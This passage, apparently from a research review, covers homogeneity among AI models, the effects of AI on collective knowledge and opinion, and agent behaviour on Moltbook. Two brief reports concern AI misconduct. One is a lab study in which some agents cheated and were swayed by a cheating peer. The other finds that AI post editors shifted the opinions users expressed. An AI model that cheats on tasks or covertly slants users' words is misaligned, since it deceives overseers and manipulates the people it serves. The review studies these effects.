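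The reported correlations are even higher for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro compares this with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

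This figure exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so every model's error includes the unpredictability of the event. If two forecasters predicted coin tosses, and each said 50% plus or minus an independent error of about 10 points, their errors by this definition would still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or 0.96. A fair comparison would calculate the correlation between individual human forecasters on the same 568 questions.

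When someone consults three assistants, the assistants' errors don't cancel if the models share a flaw or if the question misleads everyone. The cause matters for the remedy, though, because a more varied set of models can reduce only the part of the correlation that comes from the models.

### Answers where any answer would do

Open-ended requests have no correct answer for models to converge on. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 such requests from real users and had each of more than 70 models answer every request 50 times. They report 25 of the models in detail. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

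For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between a model's own answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models appeared to produce two main groups of answers, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver.

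Random pairs of answers had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter comparison from pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

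Schaeffer and colleagues also show that the two groups of metaphors for time are an artefact of plotting the data in two dimensions. Of the answers from 43 models that the original team shared with them, 90% used the river and 3% used weaving. This refutes the description of two clusters, but it makes the models look even more alike on this request. The answers still need to be compared with people's, because people have called time a river since antiquity.

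Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, compares models with humans and doesn't use embeddings. Parikh asked 105 models, eight times each, to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and to pick a word with no category given. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, and "hammer" made up 95% of those for tools. When given no category, the models picked "serendipity" 46% of the time.

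Earlier research recorded people's first answers in 20 of these categories. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, compared with 36% of people's, and the models were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. For example, 31% of people said "oak" first, so two people would both say it about 10% of the time, while two answers drawn from the models would both be "oak" about 90% of the time. The people were American students around 2004, and they were listing as many examples as they could, so the tasks don't match exactly. But a more varied group would probably have widened the gap.

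This is mostly a bias that each model has on its own and shares with the others, since asking one model for a tree eight times would usually reveal it. It becomes a problem for the population when people expect a second model to give a different answer. Asking for originality doesn't necessarily help. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were "durian" and 34% were "rambutan".

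### Are newer models more alike?

How much models seem to have converged depends on the measure. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When models from different companies listed unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between their answers (1 minus the cosine similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues turned each list of uses into a single embedding, so lists that became more alike in length or layout might also seem closer in content.

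*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 25 measures to track five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. The distance between whole-answer embeddings fell by 10%, in line with Patel and colleagues' result. But when the team matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance between models rose by 9.6%. In a test on 90 pairs of answers, sentence matching agreed better with people's judgments of meaning (a correlation of 0.61, against 0.42 for whole-answer embeddings).

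The distance between models changed significantly on 21 measures, and on 14 of those the models moved apart. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of 22 measures. If this pattern holds more widely, a population of agents that runs on one model is losing variety, while a population spread over several may be keeping more of it. Parikh's data on one-word answers show no clear overall trend. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families became more conformist from release to release, but several recent Claude models moved away from the common answers.

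The causes of the similarity are also uncertain. Shared web text and training on one another's output could both contribute. In three open model families with published intermediate versions, Parikh found that the largest shift towards the common answers came with supervised fine-tuning, when a raw model learns from example responses. The raw models already ranked the common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories when limited to the popular answers, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing tendency.

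### Better stories that are more alike

People who take ideas from these models can carry the similarity into their own work. Patel and colleagues describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which some writers had access to AI-generated story ideas and others worked alone. Readers judged the AI-assisted stories more creative and better written, but they were more similar to one another.

Each writer gains from accepting an assistant's good idea and loses almost nothing when other writers receive a similar one. A test of one writer with one assistant would therefore show only the improvement. Whether the loss of variety matters depends on how people use the stories. Someone who reads one story is better off with the assisted version, while an editor choosing 20 for a collection might prefer less polished but more varied stories.

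The experiment compared writing done with help from one AI system to writing done without help, so it doesn't show how much variety would survive if writers used different models. Parikh's results suggest that using different models would restore only some of the lost variety, at least for short and simple choices.

### One warning and an empty road

Similar responses do the most damage when success depends on agents choosing differently. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads each day. If n of the N drivers take a road, the trip lasts 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent knew its own recent travel times, and the researchers varied the daily message sent to all the agents.

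| Daily message | Average travel time | Average departure from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | 48 points |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes | 23 points |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | 13 points |
| The tip, plus a warning that others may follow it | 95 minutes | 47 points |

Without a message, nearly all the agents switched roads every day, so the traffic jam moved with them. With the warning, about 96% stayed on one road for all 100 rounds of the game. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road spends 95 minutes on a trip that would take 26 on the other. The agents avoided the nearly empty road because of a prediction that others would fill it, so the prediction did not come true.

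Sharing a model did not by itself cause the jam, since the same agents split almost evenly when they received only the tip. Fifty identical agents that each tossed a fair coin would average 60.8 minutes. Jams form when a message moves the agents' shared response far from 50:50. In smaller groups of 20, the average was 65 minutes when only five agents received the warning and the rest received yesterday's travel times, compared with 71 when nobody received the warning and 95 when everyone did.

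Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes with the same warning. Some people consistently followed the warning and others consistently went against it, which may be why traffic stayed balanced between the roads. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, so the agents bore most of the delay, which the group's average of 71 minutes does not show.

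The size of the effect varied between models. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini reasoned before answering, it averaged 70 to 75 minutes with the warning and no longer stuck to one road. At its default reasoning setting, GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck even without the warning. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess one another. Ezaki and colleagues attribute the jam to the agents' similarity, but they did not test a mix of models, which would be the most direct check.

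### When the judge resembles the writer

Similarity also matters when one model evaluates another's work. Kim and colleagues studied this by using a model's own answers as the answer key. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets only 60 right, all among the judge's 80. If the two give the same wrong answer to 12 of the 20 questions they both miss, the judge awards 72 points instead of 60. A stronger model that gets 90 right, including all of the judge's 80, would receive only 86 if it gave the same wrong answer as the judge to six of the ten questions they both miss. In real models, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

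Shared errors can mislead even a judge with no preference for machine-written text, and many ranking systems appear to have such a preference. Retrieval researchers use the term "source bias" for the tendency to favour machine-written text over human text of similar content. Dai and colleagues introduced the term in a 2024 study, which found that search systems based on neural networks tended to rank machine-written versions of documents above human ones, while older systems that match words did not. One explanation they offer is that machine-written text has a more focused meaning, so a neural system can match it to a query more easily.

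The effect of a slight preference can grow if what ranks well influences what people and models write next. Suppose machine-written pages make up 10% of a collection, and a ranker prefers them to equally good human pages 60% of the time. If each new collection has the same mix as the results people saw in the previous round, the ratio of machine to human text rises by half each round. The machine share reaches 46% after five rounds and 87% after ten. Real collections change more slowly, because old pages remain and people keep writing regardless of rank. In a 2024 simulation, Chen and colleagues repeatedly added language models' answers to the collection that a question-answering system searched. Machine-written text consistently outranked human text, which became less visible.

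Language models also favour machine-written text when they choose on a user's behalf. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) asked models to recommend one of two products, which were in fact the same item described once by a person and once by a language model. The models consistently favoured the machine-written description. If shopping assistants behave this way, sellers who write their own descriptions will lose sales to those who use AI, whatever the quality of their goods.

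But the machine-written descriptions may simply have been better. The writing models worked from detailed product data, not the human description, so they could have included useful facts that the person left out. Style is another possible cause. The researchers changed one of their prompts because its descriptions sounded overstated next to the human ones. The choosing models also favoured GPT-3.5's descriptions only slightly, which would be odd if they were responding only to machine authorship. A stricter test would keep the facts, length and tone the same within each pair and vary only the author.

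Models don't seem to favour their own writing in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the study's results and found no sign that models chose their own descriptions more often than other models chose them, though with so few models it could have missed a small difference. If all models share a preference for machine-written text, a company that brings in a rival's model as an independent judge will remove any favouritism towards its own model but not that shared preference.

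## What changes when people's beliefs and contributions are part of the loop?

People read what AI systems write or recommend, repeat some of it, and produce much of the text that later systems learn from. AI can therefore distort an information ecosystem by changing what people believe and pass on, or how much new knowledge they produce.

### When AI edits what people say to each other

For more than two years, LinkedIn offered to improve users' posts before they published them. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues tested whether such edits change the opinion a post expresses (*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, 2026). They instructed nine language models to write posts from human arguments or improve existing posts on 13 contested topics, while preserving the author's voice and meaning. Five text classifiers together scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

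The edits moved opinions in consistent directions. Google's Gemma 3 12B made a set of Twitter posts more favourable to five of six topics and less favourable to atheism. The five included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so some of the shift may come from softening hostile language rather than from a political leaning. Models from different companies mostly shifted posts in similar directions. A model's stated opinion only moderately predicted how it would edit (a correlation of 0.41). The models expressed positive views of atheism, for example, but tended to make posts less favourable to it.

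### How a small shift accumulates

Tsirtsis and colleagues then worked out what happens when many people's posts pass through the same editor. Each person i starts with an opinion x_i(0) and repeatedly updates it:

x_i(t+1) = λ × x_i(0) + (1 − λ) × Σ_j W_ij f(x_j(t)).

λ is stubbornness, the weight people give their initial opinion. W_ij is the share of i's attention that goes to person j, and f turns the opinion j holds into the one readers see after AI edits it. Without AI, f(x) = x, and the model is the Friedkin–Johnsen model of 1990, which researchers have tested in experiments with people.

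Suppose the editor adds 0.02 to every opinion, everyone is equally influential, and λ, the weight people give their initial opinions, is 0.2. The average opinion is 0.016 higher after one round, 0.029 after two and 0.039 after three, and it eventually settles 0.08 higher. In each round, people absorb 80% of the shift in what they read, and the editor then adds another 0.02 to their next posts. Of the final 0.08, 0.02 is the individual bias and the network adds the other 0.06. In general, a constant edit of b eventually shifts the average by b(1 − λ)/λ, which is larger than b if λ is less than half. The whole shift comes from the repeated edits, because this kind of averaging, unlike conformity among AI agents, doesn't enlarge a majority by itself.

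A constant shift would eventually push some opinions off the end of the scale. For their proofs, Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore use f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν, which pulls every opinion part of the way towards a fixed opinion ν. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced, the final shift in the average opinion equals the shift from editing the initial opinions once, multiplied by

(1 − λ)/[λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)].

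With λ = 0.2 and m = 0.9, the multiplier is about 2.9. It is lower than the 4 in the first example because the edits get weaker as opinions approach ν. With λ = 0.6, the multiplier is about 0.6, so a stubborn population dampens the bias.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, applying Gemma's measured edits to the posts of 60% of them. Across the levels of stubbornness and starting opinions they tried, the largest shift in average opinion on abortion was 8.9 times the one-off bias. The simulated users take every edited post at face value, whereas real readers might discount posts that sound machine-polished. The researchers did not measure the effect on real users' opinions.

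### The Grok audit

AI can also change how people understand a post without altering it. The "Explain this post" feature on X sends a post to Grok, xAI's language model, which returns three short claims as context. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature with X's published prompt and ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classified the resulting 1,170 claims.

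For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. After adjusting for repeated measurements of the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts (95% interval: 9 to 38 points).

They then removed each of the prompt's four guidelines in turn. Only the guideline asking for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" clearly affected the imbalance. Including it widened the gap in support by about 20 points, and without it the gap was not statistically significant.

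The comparison between the two sides assumes that their posts deserved equal support, which might not be true if, for example, one side's posts contained more factual claims that evidence could back up. The guideline test mostly avoids this problem because it uses the same posts with and without the guideline. Both results come from posts on one topic from 2016, and the audit did not measure whether the claims changed anyone's mind. But the guideline was part of every request, so a single sentence could bias the context for everyone who used the feature.

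### When AI learns from what people repeat

Tsirtsis and colleagues' editor never changes. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, add retraining, so that errors can pass from AI to people and back. Let E be the average error in people's beliefs and q the error in AI output, both measured as distance from the truth. In the long run, they follow

E′ = (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)αE + μ(1 − κ)q] and q′ = γq + (1 − γ)E.

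People get a share μ of their information from AI and the rest from one another. Sharing between people multiplies errors by α, a filter removes a fraction κ of the AI's errors, and people catch or forget a fraction δ of what remains. When developers retrain the AI, they give its earlier data a weight of γ.

As with networks of models trained on one another's output, errors die out if the spectral radius of the system is below 1. Here that is equivalent to

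(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ(1 − κ)] < 1.

As long as the retraining weight γ is below 1, it affects how quickly errors grow or fade but not which of the two happens.

Bos and Bosi conclude that more reliance on AI requires more filtering, even in networks that would be stable without AI. Their condition doesn't support this if δ stays fixed. The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of α and 1 − κ, and 1 − κ is never more than 1. If (1 − δ)α is below 1, so that the network is stable without AI, the condition holds for any share of AI and the necessary filtering is zero. In this version of the model, AI repeats errors but doesn't add new ones. If AI kept adding a fixed amount of error, a stable network would have a lasting error, but it would not grow without limit.

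AI can cause instability if it makes people check less. Bos and Bosi model this in an extension where people check less as AI becomes more common or less accurate. Suppose α = 1.1, people get 20% of their information from AI, and nobody filters it. If people catch 20% of errors, the left side of the condition is 0.86 and errors fade. If they catch only 5%, it is 1.03 and errors grow. Filtering out 14% of the AI's errors would then be just enough to restore stability. The equations are accurate only for beliefs close to the truth, so they can indicate when errors start to grow but not how large they eventually become.

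### Cheap answers from the middle

AI can narrow public knowledge even if everything it provides is true. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates 25 people learning about a subject whose ideas form a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, a person can buy a sample from the whole distribution, buy a discounted AI sample from the middle, or do nothing. The AI covers only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which leaves out roughly 40% of the distribution. Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent samples.

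People earn more when their sample brings this picture closer to the truth, so neglected ideas become more valuable. People who notice this can profit by seeking those ideas out, but they may not notice quickly enough.

Peterson measured how far public beliefs were from the truth with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 with no discount on AI samples, 0.22 with a 20% discount and 0.40 with a 50% discount. The AI's truncated distribution is about 0.5 from the truth. Peterson reports that the 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount does, and the 50% discount 3.2 times further, but the second ratio is about 4.4 when calculated from the distances.

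The size of the loss depends heavily on two assumptions besides the discount. The first is that every ten rounds, a new generation treats the existing public picture as the full range of knowledge, and the AI's limits shrink to match, much as in model collapse. Without this turnover, the tails still become thinner, but the loss doesn't get worse over time. The second is that the AI samples narrowly. The effect nearly disappears if the AI covers everything within two standard deviations. Real AI answers are often far more than 20% cheaper than doing the research, but a good assistant probably covers more than the middle 60% of a subject. The damage is also smaller when people learn faster which samples are valuable.

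### When good advice replaces learning

In Peterson's model, AI harms public knowledge because its samples are incomplete. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model unbiased AI advice in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* and find that the harm grows as the advice becomes more accurate.

A good decision in this model requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as a particular patient's symptoms. People put effort into understanding their own situation, and in doing so also learn things that are useful to others. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants working code, but a public explanation of the fix would help many others. Each person's contribution to general knowledge is too small to affect their own results, so they ignore it when deciding how much effort to put in.

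In simplified notation, a person chooses the effort h at which

k × G(X) × G′(Y) = h^(1/ε).

X is the precision of general knowledge, and Y is the precision of the person's knowledge of their own situation. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the estimate. G is the probability that an estimate is close enough to the truth to be useful, and G′ is the rate at which this probability rises with precision. The left side is the benefit of slightly more effort, with k as a scaling constant, and the right side is the cost of that effort. The elasticity ε measures how strongly effort responds to its reward.

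AI advice adds directly to a person's precision, Y, which makes further effort less worthwhile. Without AI, effort that raises someone's precision from 1 to 2 raises their chance of a good enough estimate from 68% to 84%. If AI advice has already added 4, the same effort raises the chance only from 97.5% to 98.6%. The person is right to make less effort, and their own decisions improve at first.

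General knowledge then changes from X to X′ according to

1/X′ = 1/(X + c × h) + Σ².

The constant c is the amount of public information that each unit of effort adds, and it is larger in communities that share findings widely. Σ² represents change in the world, which makes old knowledge less accurate. If effort falls, new findings no longer make up for this loss, so X falls. This lowers G(X), which further reduces the reward for effort.

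Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity, ε. When general knowledge is scarce, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 6, people's actual effort falls to an eighth, so knowledge keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 2, their effort falls only to half, so knowledge recovers. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the dividing line is 4.

Above 4, there can be a tipping point in general knowledge. A community that starts below it loses all its general knowledge, while one that starts above it keeps a high level. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy every community collapses. Below 4, there is no tipping point, but more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge. In both cases, under a mild technical condition, raising accuracy beyond a best level makes people worse off in the long run. Acemoglu and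 colleagues therefore consider limiting the accuracy of AI advice, if necessary after suspending the advice until general knowledge recovers.

An elasticity above 4 is very high, since halving the reward would cut effort by about 94% or more. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate the elasticity. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the research, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), notes that learning responds less in professions with mandatory training.

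Total collapse also depends on the assumption that knowledge of one's own situation is worthless without general knowledge, which is doubtful when the advice is an instruction people can follow. The basic model assumes that AI doesn't teach general knowledge, although assistants explain general subjects all the time. The model also keeps the AI's accuracy fixed as human knowledge disappears, which may make advice a more durable substitute for effort than it really is.

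### Are people contributing less?

The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity there fell by 25% relative to other websites within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), the drops were largest for the most widely used programming languages. Other research found that the decline was concentrated among newer users.

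Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined what kinds of questions people still ask on Stack Overflow. They had an AI system classify a sample of 54,600 questions, mostly about Python, from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The fall in basic questions was concentrated in topics that Stack Overflow had already covered extensively, where language models had plenty of training data.

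These figures are shares, so they don't show that people are asking more advanced questions. If the share rose from 15% to 54% while the total number of questions fell by more than about 72%, the number of advanced questions also fell. The drop in easy questions may also be a small loss if most already had good answers, because people can still use those answers online until they go out of date.

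*What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a smaller site for blockchain programmers, dropped from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. The typical wait for a first answer rose to nearly 13 hours. It is hard to tell how much of this ChatGPT caused. In 2020, highly rated experts wrote 53.5% of the answers that askers accepted, but by 2022 they wrote only 10.9%, so the site was losing its experts before ChatGPT could have had much effect. A downturn in cryptocurrency markets could also explain some of the drop in questions.

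Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, found no comparable fall on Reddit. They compared 26 communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities over the same months. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. The share of posts written by AI rose only two or three percentage points more in the advice communities, too little to hide a large loss of human posts.

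Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT's release and found differences between types of community as large as the effects in earlier studies. In their own data, posts in communities for casual curiosity fell 18% after the release, but these communities had already been shrinking at about that rate. They argue that comparing Stack Overflow with other websites does not separate ChatGPT's effect from anything else that affected only Stack Overflow.

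This weakens the 25% estimate as a measure of ChatGPT's effect, but it doesn't show that Stack Overflow was unaffected. Reddit offers companionship and personal experience as well as facts, and language models were useful for programming early on. Ibrahim and Zaki's main estimate also covers only the first six months, when many people had not yet started using AI.

### A shared archive

Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, combine several of these loops in one model. People and AI both learn from a shared archive, such as Wikipedia, and both add to it. The size of the archive, K, changes at the rate

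dK/dt = α_H × H + α_A × Q × g − δ_K × K.

H is human skill, Q is the number of questions people ask AI, and g is the share of AI output that moderators let in. The coefficients α_H and α_A determine how much people and AI contribute, and δ_K is the rate at which material disappears or becomes obsolete. Four more equations describe the archive's quality, the AI's skill, human skill and the number of questions. Less skilled people ask AI more questions, which can bring more AI text into the archive.

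With α_H = 0.5 and α_A = 0.05, the archive and human skill both grow larger than without AI, and quality is slightly lower. If the two values are swapped and people also learn more from AI than from the archive, quality, human skill and AI skill all decline. Nettasinghe and Zhao report that stricter moderation prevents this collapse. But they also changed α_H to 0.25 and α_A to 0.30, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moderation, because people contributed five times as much per unit of skill as in the collapsing case.

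They also fitted the archive equation to Wikipedia's monthly data for the 33 months before and after ChatGPT's release, using page views for Q and the number of active editors for H. The human coefficient fell from 0.70 to 0.22, and the AI coefficient rose from almost zero to 0.96. This means the number of new pages came to track page views more closely and editor numbers less closely. That shift could have causes other than AI taking over much of the writing, and the researchers did not identify any AI-written pages.

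### When AI makes learning and contributing easier

AI may also increase what people know and share. It can explain difficult material, help someone write up a solution, and direct readers to human discussions. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found that Google's AI-generated search summaries increased comments by 12% in the Reddit communities that Google indexes, with no detectable change in posts. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study in which AI helped customer service agents by giving them relevant background information.

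The models allow for good outcomes as well as bad ones, and each has a parameter that largely decides between them.

| Model | Deciding parameter | Better outcome | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Stubbornness (λ) | People keep most of the weight on their initial opinions, which dampens the AI's bias | People mostly follow what they read, which amplifies it |
| Bos and Bosi | Share of errors that people catch (δ) | People keep checking, so errors fade | AI weakens checking until errors grow |
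| Peterson | Range of ideas that AI covers | AI omits only very rare ideas | AI covers only the middle |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | How quickly AI improves the pooling of knowledge (η) | Pooling improves faster than effort falls | Effort falls faster than pooling improves |
| Nettasinghe and Zhao | Human and AI contribution rates (α_H and α_A) | People supply most new material | AI supplies most of it and moderation is lax |

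The parameter η comes from an extension of Acemoglu and colleagues' model in which more accurate AI also helps people pool their findings, in effect increasing the number of people whose discoveries reach one another. If η is below ε/2, general knowledge still disappears as accuracy increases without limit. With an elasticity (ε) of 5, η would have to exceed 2.5 to prevent this, so each extra unit of precision in the AI's advice would eventually have to make the pool of people about 12 times larger. With an elasticity of 2, the pool would have to grow only about 2.7 times. At moderate accuracy, a smaller improvement in pooling could still outweigh the lost effort.

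AI can also produce general knowledge without human effort, especially in fields like formal mathematics, where a computer can check the results. When Acemoglu and colleagues add a steady flow of such knowledge to their model, general knowledge no longer falls to zero. More accurate personal advice still lowers the level where general knowledge settles, because the flow of AI discoveries in the model doesn't increase with the accuracy of the advice.

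## How well do the simulations match what is seen on real platforms?

Most of the AI populations described so far existed only in lab experiments or mathematical models. Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, allows a partial check of those findings because thousands of people have sent agents there for their own purposes. The site copies Reddit's design. Agents post in themed communities, comment and vote, while people can only read.

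For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected nearly 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months. The site reported over 1.5 million registered agents, but only about 185,000 ever posted or commented. Nearly 124,000 were active in the busiest week, and weekly activity later fell by more than 90%.

### Attention on Moltbook

On Moltbook, about 0.5% of posts received roughly 62% of all comments. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. Reddit's is also heavy-tailed, but Moltbook has somewhat fewer very large discussions relative to large ones.

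Attention also fades quickly. De Marzo and colleagues found that the percentage growth in a post's comments each half hour falls roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as on Twitter. Exact inverse proportion would make the growth rate at ten hours a tenth of the rate at one hour, but their fitted exponent of 1.23 implies about a seventeenth.

These similarities are weak evidence that agents behave like people. A feed that ranks posts by votes makes popular posts more visible whoever reads it, and many processes in which attention attracts more attention produce a heavy tail. The agents' conversations are unlike human ones. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of authors never returned to their own threads in the first 40 days, and that only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms. They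 also report that an agent's karma, its running total of votes, had little connection with the quality of its content. That would be a distortion if karma is judged against quality, but 97% of comments received no upvotes, so there were few votes that could have been distorted.

Political persuasion was rare on Moltbook and concentrated in a few communities. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to label 673,127 posts and classified 1% as political propaganda, meaning political posts that use rhetorical techniques to push an attitude or action. These made up 42% of all political posts. Five of the 4,662 communities contained 70% of the propaganda. This partly reflects their size, since the largest community had 56% of the propaganda and 62% of all posts.

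Only 1,402 of 93,714 agents posted any political propaganda, and 50 of those wrote 49% of it. Other agents mostly didn't join in, since 69% of the comments under these posts were neither political nor propaganda. The pattern looks more like a few operators' campaigns than a collective bias. The estimate that 1% of posts were propaganda is sensitive to small labeling errors, although the model's labels agreed fairly well with those of two experts. If the model wrongly flagged just 0.5% of ordinary posts, about half of the posts it flagged would be errors.

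### Do the agents influence one another?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for influence in two ways. They first divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks and checked whether each block was closer in meaning to the best-rated posts of the previous block than to the worst-rated ones. The result was about the same when they shuffled the votes. They then compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. Its later posts moved no closer to that post than to a random one from the same day.

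This is the most direct evidence against influence on Moltbook, but an average of zero can hide agents that move in opposite directions. The second test also used blocks of around 20 posts on each side of a comment, while *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of only seven posts per agent. The results therefore probably describe unusually prolific agents, which Li, Li and Zhou found to be the least changeable.

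Feng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that agents respond strongly to social rewards. In their data, agents, especially popular ones, wrote more than half of their posts after their most upvoted one. But an agent that posts at a steady rate and gets its most upvoted post a third of the way through its time on the platform will write two thirds of its posts afterwards, even if it never sees the votes. Such early success was likely on Moltbook. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32% in early February, when a surge in new posts outpaced the comments.

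The complaints that Feng and colleagues report are more persuasive evidence. On 9 February, 96% of new posts followed a fixed format for trading a digital token. In communities devoted to other subjects, 305 of the 886 posts that discussed this activity complained about it. Agents, or the people prompting them, evidently noticed that trading posts were filling their feeds.

A community can also become more uniform without any influence between its members. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 communities for 100 days. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of them and less alike in eight, while the site as a whole became more diverse. Long-staying agents didn't grow more alike. However, newcomers already resembled the community they joined (a similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen community), and agents that fitted in stayed slightly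 longer. Some of the resemblance must come from the topic, since newcomers to a digital currency forum will usually post about digital currency. The agents' public profiles explained little of the match, but the researchers could not see the agents' private instructions.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), a randomized laboratory experiment, suggests why influence between agents may be uneven. It placed agents in teams with another agent that cheated, behaved honestly or stayed silent. The cheating peer affected some models, but not the three that already cheated most. Its message mattered mainly when it arrived while a model was still deciding what to do. GPT agents never read the message because they submitted their work as soon as it passed the tests.

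Differences in memory, repetition and rewards could explain much of the gap between Moltbook and the naming game. Agents in the game always see their latest meetings and earn points for matching. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that memory files on Moltbook are optional and usually don't contain a full browsing history. Moltbook agents also rarely face the same choice repeatedly and have no comparable reward for agreeing. The lack of a sitewide consensus therefore doesn't contradict the laboratory results, but it shows that putting many agents in one place isn't enough to reproduce them.

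### Operators, instructions and models

Two agents on Moltbook may sound alike because one influenced the other, but they may also share an owner, a set of instructions or a language model. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. The site's security was so weak that people could also post directly under an agent's name.

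Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average to get the coefficient of variation, which is near 0 for an agent that posts on a fixed schedule. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. After a 44-hour shutdown of the site, agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, which supports the distinction. Li also traced six viral phenomena, including agents founding a religion, and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

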